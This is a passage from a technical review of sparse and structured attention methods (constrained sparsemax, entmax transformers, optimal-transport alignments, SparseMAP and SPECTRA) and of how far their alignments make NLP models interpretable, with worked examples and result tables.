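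| 1 | 1.2, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
| 3 | −0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 0.15, 0.85 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The first two words have used up their credit by the third step, so all the weight goes to the third.

Some source words need a higher attention limit than others, because one German compound may become several English words. The best results came from training a separate network to predict each word's fertility, which set its limit. Malaviya and colleagues also added an artificial token with no limit to the end of each source sentence. Without it, a long translation could exhaust the limits of all the source words and leave the network with no valid weights. A small bonus for words that had not reached their limit made the network less likely to skip them.

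They compared the functions on three language pairs with fairly small training sets. The repetition score counts words and phrases that the model repeats more often than the reference translation does. The dropped-word score is the percentage of source words that have a counterpart in the reference but none in the model's translation. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Language pair | Attention | BLEU | Repetition | Dropped words |
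|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Softmax | 29.51 | 3.37 | 5.89 |
| German to English | Sparsemax | 29.73 | 3.18 | 5.90 |
| German to English | Constrained sparsemax | 29.85 | 2.67 | 5.23 |
| Japanese to English | Softmax | 20.36 | 13.48 | 23.30 |
| Japanese to English | Sparsemax | 21.28 | 13.09 | 22.40 |
| Japanese to English | Constrained sparsemax | 21.31 | 11.40 | 21.59 |
| Romanian to English | Softmax | 29.67 | 2.45 | 5.59 |
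| Romanian to English | Sparsemax | 29.97 | 2.19 | 5.60 |
| Romanian to English | Constrained sparsemax | 29.77 | 1.98 | 5.44 |

The cap reduced repetition by about a fifth on German and Romanian, and somewhat less on Japanese. BLEU hardly changed relative to plain sparsemax.

Malaviya and colleagues describe the resulting alignments as compact and interpretable, but again the evidence is a few plots. In one, the softmax network kept attending to the German for "last hundred" and repeated the phrase in English, while the constrained network did not. A reader can see from this plot why the repetition happened, which is more than most attention plots show. But the cap limits a word's total weight, not its number of alignments. A word with a credit of 1 could still be active at ten steps with a weight of 0.1 each time.

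### A separate α for every head

The networks above had only one attention mechanism to inspect. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) applied entmax to the transformer, whose attention heads may need different amounts of sparsity. Its translation model had 144 heads in three groups of 48. One group linked source words to each other, another linked each word of the translation to the words already written, and the third linked the translation to the source.

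Each head had its own α, set to 1 + sigmoid(a), where a is a number learned separately for each head. The sigmoid function's output lies between 0 and 1, so α could fall anywhere between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). Correia and colleagues worked out how the attention weights change with α, so that training could adjust a using gradients, as it does the model's other parameters.

| Data | Softmax | 1.5-entmax in every head | Learned α |
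|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

The learned version beat softmax on all four, though by less than 0.2 points on three of them. It trained at 75% of softmax's speed. *AdaSplash* (2025) later made entmax fast enough for very long texts.

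Most heads became denser early in training, and some turned sparse after about a thousand steps. Correia and colleagues took this as a sign that heads benefit from attending widely while the network is still uncertain. By the end, the heads that linked source words to each other had split into a very sparse group, with α near 2, and a denser one. Across the model, a noticeable share of heads were fully dense. Training did not reward sparsity itself, so a head became sparse only if that helped translation. Correia and colleagues concluded that entirely sparse transformers may not be best. Someone interpreting the model will therefore find as many active edges in some heads as with softmax.

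They showed density as distributions and gave no overall average. Treviso, Góis and colleagues (2021) gave one for a different model in *Predicting Attention Sparsity in Transformers*. They continued training RoBERTa, a language model with 144 heads that fills in missing words, with 1.5-entmax in every head. About 98% of the attention weights were zero on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This still leaves many active edges, because a text of 512 tokens has 262,144 possible edges per head. If about 2% are active, about 5,100 remain in each head and some 740,000 in the whole model.

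No one can read that many edges one by one, so Correia and colleagues looked for heads with a recognisable job.

| Job of the head | Measure | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the previous token | Median weight on that token | 93.5% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Joins the fragments of a split word | Score of the best head | 80% or less | 85.6% | 89.8% |
| Links a question word to the question mark | Average weight on the question mark | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% |

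The fragment-joining head shows the clearest benefit from sparsity. It sits in the first layer, leaves most words alone, and spreads its weight over two or three neighbouring tokens when they belong to one word. Its zero weights make this pattern easy to spot. The other heads' roles were almost as easy to see in the softmax model. The question head even learned an α of 1.05, which is nearly softmax, so it worked without much sparsity.

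The heads also differed more in where they attended than they did under softmax, which should make their functions easier to tell apart. Correia and colleagues say their work concerns the behaviour of heads more than explanations for predictions. They did not remove a head to see whether the translation changed.

### Checking against human word alignments

Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021) tested the claims about both accuracy and interpretability in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, training translation transformers on five language pairs. Compared with softmax, 1.5-entmax ranged from 0.3 BLEU points worse to 0.7 better, and sparsemax from 1.9 worse to 0.8 better. These results support the view that 1.5-entmax loses little or no accuracy. Correia and colleagues' largest gain came on English-German, where learning α raised the score from 26.0 to 26.9. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary softmax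 model reached 27.6 on the same task, using a comparable measure, so details of training evidently mattered more than the attention function.

For interpretability, they compared the attention from translation to source with word alignments that people had made for German and English sentences. The alignment error rate is zero if the two agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for the average of all heads in a layer and for the best head in each layer, and then averaged over layers. They also read the weights in two ways, either at the step that produces a word or at the next step, when the model takes that word as input. The second reading gives these figures:

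| Attention | Error, heads averaged | Error, best head per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| Sparsemax | 82.3 | 55.0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Rectified linear attention | 59.2 | 52.4 |

Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax did slightly worse than softmax on both readings. Agreement with human alignments measures plausibility, so this doesn't show that the sparse weights were less faithful. It does count against the idea that cutting the number of active alignments leaves the ones a person would choose.

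The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Its weights don't have to sum to one, so a head can give every word a weight of zero. Under softmax or entmax, a head must still distribute its weight when no word is relevant, and an earlier study had found a translation model that put it on the end-of-sentence symbol. This may partly explain why exact zeros alone did not improve the alignments.

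Frequent empty heads were a sign of a poor translation. Zhang and colleagues ranked the sentence pairs in their training data by how often the heads linking translation to source switched off, then examined 100 pairs from each end of the ranking. About 95% of the pairs with the fewest empty heads were good translations, compared with about 1% of those with the most.

Sparse attention may also give weak results because it leaves out words the model needs. *Evidential Softmax for Sparse Multimodal Distributions in Deep Generative Models* (2021) suggests this for sparsemax and 1.5-entmax, based on a comparison with a function that keeps more source words active. In its example, sparsemax and 1.5-entmax each attended to two words and started a German sentence with the wrong word. But softmax attended to every word and made the same mistake as 1.5-entmax, so the example is weak evidence.

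### Summarisation, where sparsemax failed at first

Most words in a translation correspond to something in the source. A summary is more loosely related to its article, so summarisation is a harder test of what attention weights mean. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) studied 64 of the heads in a transformer that summarises news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Half were in the encoder, which reads the article, and half linked the decoder, which writes the summary, to the article.

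Using sparsemax in the encoder set about 97% of the attention weights there to zero and barely changed ROUGE-1, which was 38.73, compared with 38.76 for the softmax model. When Baan and colleagues extended sparsemax to the whole model, ROUGE fell to roughly half its normal score. Keeping softmax in the top decoder layer brought ROUGE-1 back to 38.51, and keeping it in just one head of that layer brought it back to 38.30.

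That head was the copy head, which the model uses to copy words from the article into the summary. Baan and colleagues suspected that sparsemax interfered with calculating the training error or with copying words outside the model's vocabulary, but they had not tested this. The idea is plausible because an unusual name can enter the summary only by copying, so the model cannot produce it if the name's copying weight is exactly zero.

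The sparse heads looked easier to interpret. Baan and colleagues measured how strongly each head favoured particular parts of speech, named entities such as people and places, or neighbouring words. The sparsemax heads scored higher than the softmax heads on the first two measures. They also seemed to matter more, since switching off a single head made a statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1 for nine heads in the sparsemax model but only for the copy head in the softmax model.

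Baan and colleagues then pruned the models by continuing training with a penalty on the number of heads in use. They had expected to remove fewer heads from the sparse model because its heads appeared more specialised, but they removed 43 of its 64 heads with little loss, against 34 in the softmax model. The 21 remaining heads included all eight of the exempted softmax heads and only 13 of the 56 sparsemax heads. The two results are compatible because a head can matter when it is suddenly removed and still be replaceable once the others have had time to adjust.

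Baan and colleagues therefore questioned whether sparsity makes attention more transparent. Pruning could also help a reader by leaving 21 heads to study instead of 30, but it removed most of the heads that had specialised in grammar or named entities. The remaining heads mainly attended to neighbouring positions. One of the ten remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the". This pattern is easy to describe, but Baan and colleagues could not see what it had to do with summarising.

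## Optimal transport with a fixed number of aligned pairs

With sparsemax and entmax, the number of active alignments depends on the scores, so it may not be small. Swanson and colleagues built a model that lets its designer set the number beforehand. It compares two texts by aligning sentences or words in one with those in the other. In its strictest form, it used six pairs of sentences to compare two news articles, while sparsemax attention used an average of 330.

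They also wanted the prediction to depend directly on the alignment. The aligned pieces should be enough for an accurate prediction, and a reader should be able to easily trace the output back to them. So they replaced attention with optimal transport, which finds the way to move a quantity from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost.

### Moving weight between two texts

The model turns each sentence into a vector and gives every pair of sentences a cost, which is low if the two vectors are similar. Suppose the first text has two sentences, A and B, and the second has three, with these invented costs:

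| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Sentence B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each text has a total weight of one, split evenly among its sentences. A and B therefore have 1/2 each to send, and sentences 1, 2 and 3 must receive 1/3 each. A transport plan is a table of how much weight moves between each pair. With C for the costs and P for the plan:

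best plan = the P that makes the sum of Cᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ over all pairs smallest

No entry of P may be negative, and its row and column totals must match the weights of the sentences. The cheapest plan here is:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sentence B | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The fixed column totals are the main difference from ordinary attention, in which A and B could both put all their weight on the same sentence. Here sentence 3 must receive a third of the weight even though it resembles neither A nor B. The plan therefore includes the two least similar pairs, and four of the six possible alignments are active.

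### Why most pairs get no weight

For two texts with n and m sentences, there is always an optimal transport plan with at most n + m − 1 active pairs. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves this by removing loops among the active pairs.

Suppose a plan gives some weight to all four pairs that link A and B with sentences 1 and 2. Those pairs form a loop from A to 1 to B to 2 and back to A. Adding a small weight t to both A–1 and B–2 and subtracting t from both A–2 and B–1 keeps every row and column total the same, and changes the cost by t × (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.6), or −0.8t. The cost therefore keeps falling as t grows, until A–2 or B–1 reaches zero and the loop breaks. With other costs, the opposite move might lower the total instead, and if the change is zero, either move can break the loop without changing the total.

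There is therefore always a cheapest plan without loops. If you draw the n + m sentences as dots and the active pairs as lines, a drawing without loops has at most n + m − 1 lines. In the example the limit is four, which is the number of pairs the plan above uses. For two articles of 31 sentences each, the limit is 61 of 961 possible pairs.

Swanson and colleagues considered this still too many alignments to read. To reduce the number further, they used a stronger result, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which applies when both sides have the same number of points, N, and each point has a weight of 1/N. In that case, some optimal plan pairs every point with exactly one partner. The reason again involves loops. If a point splits its weight between two partners, neither partner gets its full weight from that point, so each must take the rest from another point, which must then be splitting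 its weight too. This chain eventually closes into a loop, so a plan without loops has no splitting.

Such a plan is a permutation matrix scaled by 1/N, which means it has one non-zero entry in each row and column. Its active pairs all have the same weight, so a reader doesn't have to judge whether one matters more than another.

### Copies and dummies

Two texts rarely have the same number of sentences, and a reader may not want every sentence to be aligned. Swanson and colleagues solved both problems by adding replicas and dummies until the two sides had the same number of points. A replica is a copy of a sentence, which lets that sentence align with more than one other. A dummy is a blank point that any sentence can align with at zero transport cost. After solving the enlarged problem, the model ignores every pair that includes a dummy.

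The exact-k version uses only dummies. It adds m − k of them to the first text and n − k to the second, which leaves exactly k pairs of real sentences. For exact-1 on the costs above, the first text gets two dummies and the second gets one:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sentence B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
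| Dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B would each have the lowest cost if aligned with the dummy in the last column, but only one of them can align with it. The optimal solution aligns B with the dummy, because A can then align with sentence 1 at a cost of 0.2, whereas aligning B with a real sentence would cost at least 0.3. Sentences 2 and 3 align with the two dummies in the first text, so A–1 is the only aligned pair of real sentences.

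The model could also align the last column's dummy with another dummy, but then both A and B would need real partners, at a total cost of at least 0.5. Exact-k requires all the real costs to be positive so that aligning real items with dummies wherever possible always lowers the total cost.

In the one-to-k version, every sentence in the shorter text has exactly k partners. With k = 1, the example needs a single dummy in the first text. A aligns with 1, B with 2, and the dummy with 3. In the relaxed one-to-k version, every sentence may have up to k partners or none. There are enough dummies for every sentence, so if all real pairs had positive costs, every sentence would align with a dummy and there would be no real pairs. Swanson and colleagues therefore used the negative of the cosine similarity as the cost in this version. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite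 directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way, so any pair with a similarity above zero has a lower cost than a pair with a dummy, which costs zero.

If X is the shorter text, with n sentences, and Y is the longer one, with m, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Copies of each sentence in X | Dummies added to X | Dummies added to Y | Active pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 0 | 0 | At most n + m − 1 |
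| One-to-k | k | m − kn | 0 | Exactly kn |
| Relaxed one-to-k | k | m | kn | At most kn |
| Exact-k | 1 | m − k | n − k | Exactly k |

A drawback of fixing the number of pairs is that the exact-6 model lists six whether two articles have one point in common, twenty, or none. The reader has to look at the costs or the sentences themselves to see whether the pairs amount to a match.

### Sinkhorn's method and the activity threshold

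Standard software can find the cheapest plan exactly. But it changes only in jumps, like a choice of the single top-scoring word, so it is little use for training. Swanson and colleagues used an approximation that changes smoothly. It subtracts a small reward for entropy, ε × H(P), from the total cost, so that plans which spread their weight more widely become slightly more attractive. The solution then has a simple form:

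Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ × e^(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) × vⱼ

The model finds the row factors u and the column factors v with Sinkhorn's algorithm:

1. Replace every cost C with e^(−C/ε), so that cheap pairs get large numbers.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor gives it the right total.
3. Do the same for each column, which upsets the row totals a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the totals settle.

According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard text, these steps always converge to the same plan. They use only multiplication and division, so gradients can pass back through them to the network that produces the sentence vectors.

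Take just A and B with sentences 1 and 2, each with a weight of 1/2, and let ε be 0.1.

| Stage | A–1 (cost 0.2) | A–2 (cost 0.7) | B–1 (cost 0.6) | B–2 (cost 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first row step | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.476 |
| After the first column step | 0.477 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| Final plan | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.491 |

The exact solution assigns 0.5 to each of the two low-cost pairs and zero to the others. With an ε of 1, the high-cost pairs get 0.2 each, and with an ε of 0.01 they get about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ each. Swanson and colleagues lowered ε in stages to 0.0001.

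The entropy reward keeps every weight in the ideal solution above zero, however small ε is. In *Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport*, Liu, Puigcerver and Blondel (2022) consider this a disadvantage when people need to interpret the result. Because no weight is exactly zero, Swanson and colleagues needed their cutoff of 0.01/(nm) for active alignments. When a plan's weights sum to one, their average is 1/(nm), so the cutoff is a hundredth of the average.

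The exact cutoff hardly matters for the transport models. For two 31-sentence articles, the cutoff is about 0.00001. Exact-6 gives each selected pair a weight of 1/56, or about 0.018, and gives the rest practically none. Softmax weights can fall anywhere in between, so the number counted as active depends much more on the cutoff.

If an article contains the same sentence twice, the two copies have the same cost, and Sinkhorn's algorithm splits the weight between them instead of putting it all on one, so Exact-1 would show two active pairs. Swanson and colleagues proved that adding a tiny random amount to every cost breaks all ties with probability one and raises the plan's total cost by no more than the largest amount that can be added. They rarely met this problem in practice and did not need the fix.

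Later methods limit the number of non-zero weights without relying on a tiny ε. Liu and colleagues replaced the entropy with a penalty on the squared weights, as sparsemax does, and capped the number of non-zero weights in each column of the plan. A tighter cap makes the problem harder to optimise. *Submodular Framework for Structured-Sparse Optimal Transport* (2024) sets a similar cap by choosing the active pairs step by step. Both methods can be used in mixture-of-experts models, which reduce computation by sending each token to only a few of their many sub-networks.

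### Matching articles and forum posts

Swanson and colleagues first tested the models on finding similar documents in two collections. MultiNews has about 10,000 news articles, averaging 31 sentences each, and two articles count as similar if they share a human-written summary. The other collection has about 730,000 posts, averaging 3.7 sentences each, from two technical help forums on StackExchange.

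The score for two documents was the total cost of the plan. Without labels showing which sentences to align, the model learned to give similar documents a lower total cost than dissimilar ones, by at least a set margin.

The transport models were compared with a softmax attention model, a sparsemax version, and a version that divides the scores by a small number (the temperature) before softmax to concentrate the weight. All the models used the same encoder on each collection. Precision at 1 is the percentage of searches in which the top-ranked document is a true match. The results are averages over three training runs.

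| Model | Active pairs, MultiNews | Precision at 1, MultiNews | Active pairs, StackExchange | Precision at 1, StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 637 | 96.3 | 23 | 88.0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 594 | 97.0 | 8 | 83.5 |
| Sparsemax | 330 | 97.1 | 19 | 88.3 |
| Transport, unconstrained | 48 | 97.2 | 8 | 86.1 |
| Transport, one-to-one | 19 | 96.8 | 4 | 83.9 |
| Transport, relaxed one-to-one | 19 | 94.1 | 3 | 81.8 |
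| Transport, exact-k | 6 | 96.6 | 2 | 87.8 |

Exact-k used about a fiftieth as many active pairs as sparsemax on MultiNews and about a tenth as many on StackExchange, with little or no loss in performance. It scored within 0.5 points of sparsemax on both collections. Compared with softmax, exact-6 was 0.3 points ahead on MultiNews and exact-2 was 0.2 points behind on StackExchange.

Exact-6 compares less well with the other methods on mean average precision than on precision at 1, however. Mean average precision reflects the ranks of all the true matches, and on MultiNews exact-6 scored 96.3, softmax 96.4 and sparsemax 97.7.

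The number of pairs also matters less than which sentences the model has to use. On StackExchange, exact-2 did better than one-to-one, which has twice as many pairs. One-to-one must pair every sentence of the shorter post, including any with no counterpart in the other post. This can't fully explain the result, because the relaxed version can leave sentences out and did worst of all. But it left few out, with 19 pairs on MultiNews, as many as one-to-one. It drops a sentence only if its similarity to every available partner is below zero, which may be rare for sentences on related subjects.

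The alignments in these two tests explain the score unusually well. The model encodes each sentence separately, so a pair contains information about only its two sentences. The score is the total cost of the plan, so a reader can see how much each pair contributed.

The other sentences still affect which pairs the model picks. In the earlier example, rewriting sentence 2 so that its cost with B fell from 0.3 to 0.1 would make exact-1 choose B–2 instead of A–1. The full explanation for choosing A–1 is therefore that it costs 0.2 and that no other pair costs less. A reader who sees only the chosen pair cannot check the second part.

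Sinkhorn's repeated steps make the model slower than attention. On StackExchange, one pass through the training data took 600 seconds, compared with 180 for attention, and comparing two documents with the finished model took 8.0 milliseconds instead of 4.9. The transport model was slightly smaller, with 2.0 million parameters instead of 2.4 million, because it adds no parameters to the encoder. Transport also has to be in place during training, so it can't explain a model already trained with ordinary attention.

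### What people thought of the pairs

Sparsemax and entmax had mostly not been tested on readers. Swanson and colleagues asked 8 people to rate 270 examples from StackExchange. Each example showed two similar posts and the sentence pairs that one of three models had selected: exact-2, sparsemax, or softmax with a temperature of 0.01. The raters gave scores from 0 to 2 for relevance, lack of redundancy and overall quality.

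The attention models scored higher on relevance, but Exact-2 scored higher on lack of redundancy and on overall quality. Swanson and colleagues found the attention models' higher relevance scores unsurprising, since a model that picks several versions of the same good match has fewer chances to make a mistake. Exact-2 can't do that as easily because it may use each sentence only once.

To make the comparison fair, the study showed raters only the two or three highest-weighted pairs from each attention model, though sparsemax had an average of 19 active pairs. Because raters compared three short lists, the study did not test whether a short list is easier to read than a long one. Their preference for transport suggests that it chooses a better short list, at least for posts that really are similar.

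The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The exact-2 raters saw all the pairs that made up the score, while the attention raters saw a selection from a longer list. This difference matters for faithfulness, but the raters had no way of noticing it.

### Predicting from the active alignments alone

The sufficiency test on e-SNLI, the sentence pairs with human highlights, addresses faithfulness more directly. Swanson and colleagues masked everything except each model's active alignments and the words in them. They also recorded the attention models' accuracy with all their attention weights.

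| Model | Accuracy with all weights (%) | Accuracy with active alignments only (%) | Words in active alignments (%) | Overlap with human highlights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.1 | 76.3 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 30.6 | 32.2 |
| Sparsemax | 75.0 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Transport, relaxed one-to-one | – | 82.4 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
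| Transport, exact-4 | – | 81.4 | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| Transport, exact-3 | – | 81.3 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| Transport, exact-2 | – | 81.3 | 21.6 | 27.8 |

With only three pairs of words, exact-3 was right 81.3% of the time, 5 percentage points better than softmax under the same restriction and 0.8 points worse than softmax with all its weights. Someone who reads the three pairs sees everything the model's final layers received.

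Removing a weight of zero doesn't change a weighted sum, so the 11.5-point drop for sparsemax must have another cause. It is probably that the test also masks the vectors of words with no active alignment, which the attention model may use in some other way. Part of the drop for softmax may also come from this masking rather than from the loss of small weights.

The comparison also favours transport because the transport models were trained with only a few active pairs, whereas the attention models received masked input only at test time. Swanson and colleagues acknowledge that the attention models were not trained to rely on active alignments alone. A drop in accuracy therefore shows only that the active alignments were insufficient for that particular network. An attention model trained with the same masking might have done better.

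### What an aligned pair of words means

An aligned pair is less informative on e-SNLI than on the document collections. Each e-SNLI text is a single sentence, so the model aligns words. Each word's contextual vector already includes information from the other words, and masking those words doesn't remove it.

The output is also harder to trace. The model averages the selected vectors instead of summing costs, then passes them to a small two-layer network, which can combine them in ways that the list of pairs doesn't show.

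The overlap scores give some reason to take this seriously. F1 is high only if the model selects most of the words that people highlighted and few others. Going from two pairs to three raised F1 from 27.8 to 39.8, but accuracy stayed at 81.3%, so the model did no better when its words matched people's more closely. This may be because almost any small set of word vectors carries enough information about the sentence to answer the question.

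The highlights are an imperfect standard for alignments. People marked words, sometimes in only one of the two sentences, and did not say which words corresponded. To compare the model's alignments with these highlights, Swanson and colleagues counted a word as selected if any of its alignments exceeded a second threshold, tuned to give the highest F1 on validation data. The scores therefore don't measure whether the model linked the right words to each other.

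The transport models were not especially good at the task either. Swanson and colleagues quote a result from DeYoung and colleagues for a model that selects words without aligning them. That model scored 90.3 on task F1, which is similar to accuracy here, while exact-3 scored 81.4. The word-selecting model's overlap with human highlights was 37.9, slightly below that of exact-3. The two systems differ in more than alignment, but the gap means that comparing the transport models only with softmax attention understates what a stronger model could do.

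### Reading comprehension

The last test used MultiRC, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true. People had highlighted the sentences needed to decide this.

| Model | Task F1 | Words in active alignments (%) | Overlap with human highlights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.6 | 44.7 | 21.3 |
| Sparsemax | 59.3 | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Transport, exact-2 | 62.5 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
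| Transport, exact-3 | 62.0 | 24.6 | 37.3 |

Here the transport models matched softmax on the task, and their alignments overlapped considerably more with the human highlights. Swanson and colleagues also trained versions using those highlights, which raised the overlap for exact-2 to 51.3 but lowered its task score to 61.0.

The advantage over sparsemax in agreement with people's choices depended on the encoder. The figures above come from models built on RoBERTa. When Swanson and colleagues used a smaller recurrent encoder, the overlap fell to 22.7 for exact-2 and rose to 25.0 for sparsemax, with softmax at 15.7. Two versions that allowed each sentence two partners still beat sparsemax, at 26.5 and 29.1. The cap kept the list of aligned pairs short with either encoder.

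## A budget on alignments through constrained inference

Exact-k transport sets the number of alignments by adding dummies to both texts. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) instead let the designer state the limit directly, with rules such as "each word may have at most one partner" or "at most four alignments in total". A layer inside the network then searches for the best weights that satisfy these rules.

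They wanted this control because sparse attention doesn't offer it. When they trained fusedmax to select words from film reviews, it selected between 14% and 100% of the text, depending on the random seed.

### Mixing a few whole alignments

SPECTRA builds on *SparseMAP* (Niculae, Martins and colleagues, 2018). Sparsemax attention handles each word separately, so several words can put their weight on the same partner. SparseMAP instead chooses among whole alignments. In the version relevant here, an alignment is a matching, which gives each word of the shorter sentence a different partner in the longer one. The score of a matching is the sum of the scores of its pairs.

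Choosing only the best matching would give the network no useful gradients, and weighting every matching is impractical because two ten-word sentences have 3,628,800 of them. SparseMAP returns a weighted average of a few:

weights = the average of matchings, z, that makes (s · z) − ½‖z‖² largest

Here s contains the pair scores and z contains the pair weights. The penalty is the same one that defines sparsemax. Suppose words A and B can match words 1 and 2 in two ways, and the matching A–1, B–2 scores 1 point more than A–2, B–1. SparseMAP gives the better matching a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so all four pairs are active. If the difference is 2 points or more, the better matching gets all the weight and only two pairs are active.

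The solver needs only a routine that finds the best matching. It calls the routine repeatedly, each time lowering the scores of pairs already in the mixture, and adds or drops matchings until the mixture stops improving.

Niculae and colleagues tested this in ESIM, a recurrent network that compares two sentences using attention in both directions. They used SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text.

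| Attention in ESIM | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI pairs active (%) | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | MultiNLI pairs active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.52 | 100 | 76.05 | 100 |
| SparseMAP matching | 86.05 | 15 | 76.13 | 8 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The paper describes the alignments as orders of magnitude sparser, but the reduction is about sevenfold on SNLI and twelvefold on MultiNLI. For sentences of 14 and 8 words, 15% of the possible word pairs would be about 17 active pairs, whereas a single matching has 8.

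### Rules that overlap

SparseMAP requires a fast way to find the best alignment under all the rules at once, which doesn't exist for many combinations of rules. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) removes this requirement by using a factor graph. The graph consists of yes-or-no choices, here one for each possible alignment, and rules called factors, each covering some of the choices.

Take these invented scores for the sentence pair from earlier:

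| | An | animal | is | resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| dog | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| sleeps | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Each row and each column can have its own factor, and a budget factor can cover the whole grid. The cell for "dog" and "animal" then falls under three factors, which must give it the same weight. The solver finds the best weights for each factor separately, averages the results for each cell, adjusts the separate problems to bring their solutions closer to that average, and repeats.

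Guerreiro and Martins used three sets of rules, all of which allow each hypothesis word at most one partner. The first requires every premise word to have exactly one partner, the second allows it to have one or none, and the third adds a budget, B, on the total number of alignments in the grid. With a budget of 1, the rules allow the following alignments.

| Active alignments | Total score | Exactly once | At most once | At most once, budget of 1 |
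|---|---|---|---|---|
| The–An, dog–animal, sleeps–resting | 3.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| dog–animal, sleeps–resting | 3.5 | No | Yes | No |
| dog–animal | 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| None | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| dog–animal, sleeps–animal | 2.3 | No | No | No |

The best choice is the first line under "exactly once", the second under "at most once", and the third with the budget. The "exactly once" rules force "The" to be aligned even though all its scores are negative. They are also impossible to satisfy if the premise has more words than the hypothesis, so Niculae and Martins assumed that the premise is never longer.

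With the exactly-once rules, a small network with 130,000 parameters reached 85.0% on SNLI and 70.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 84.6% and 69.4% for softmax. This network scores each pair of words using only those two words, so an alignment between "dog" and "animal" really does concern those two words, which isn't true of most models discussed so far. But words without a partner still reach the classifier by another route.

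### Why a budget of one can leave two alignments active

The table treats each alignment as either on or off. A strict choice like that would again give no useful gradients, so the layer allows any weight from 0 to 1:

weights = the z that obeys the rules and makes (s · z) − ½‖z‖² largest

The budget then limits the total weight instead of the number of active alignments. With a budget of 1, the scores above produce two active alignments, "dog–animal" with a weight of 0.75 and "sleeps–resting" with a weight of 0.25.

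Dividing the scores by a small temperature makes this rarer. Guerreiro and Martins used temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 in training and 0.001 in testing. In this example, the top two pairs would share the budget only if their scores differed by less than the temperature. Every active alignment in the SNLI examples they print has a weight of 1, but they warn that fractions can remain when the solver handles overlapping factors only approximately.

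In *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) counted the non-zero weights from a related layer, which used SparseMAP and was meant to retrieve exactly k stored images of handwritten digits. With k set to 8, the layer returned more than eight images for 40% of the queries. Multiplying the scores by ten reduced this to 5%.

Many earlier models that select words sample a binary mask instead. During training, they randomly keep each word or drop it entirely, with probabilities that the network learns. The network has to estimate its gradients from these random samples, which makes training noisy. SPECTRA's layer has no randomness and gives exact gradients, but its weights are only approximately binary.

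### Accuracy under each rule

For sentence pairs, Guerreiro and Martins used a network modelled on ESIM. It encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, scores every pair of words, and applies the rules. It then extends each word's vector with a weighted sum of its partners' vectors, and passes the result to a second encoder and a classifier. They set the budget to 4 on SNLI and 6 on MultiNLI.

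They also built a stochastic matcher for comparison. It adds random noise to the scores during training and gives each word its most probable partner during testing. The table shows F1 averaged over the three labels and three training runs. In the "alignment only" columns, the network receives the premise only through the alignments.

| Rule | SNLI, whole premise | SNLI, alignment only | MultiNLI, whole premise | MultiNLI, alignment only |
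|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ESIM) | 0.86 | – | 0.74 | – |
| Stochastic matcher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Exactly once | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| At most once | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| At most once, with budget | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

When the whole premise was available, the rules barely lowered performance on SNLI, and all three versions did slightly better than ordinary ESIM on MultiNLI. They also beat the stochastic matcher by 0.02 to 0.03 on MultiNLI, but by at most 0.01 on SNLI.

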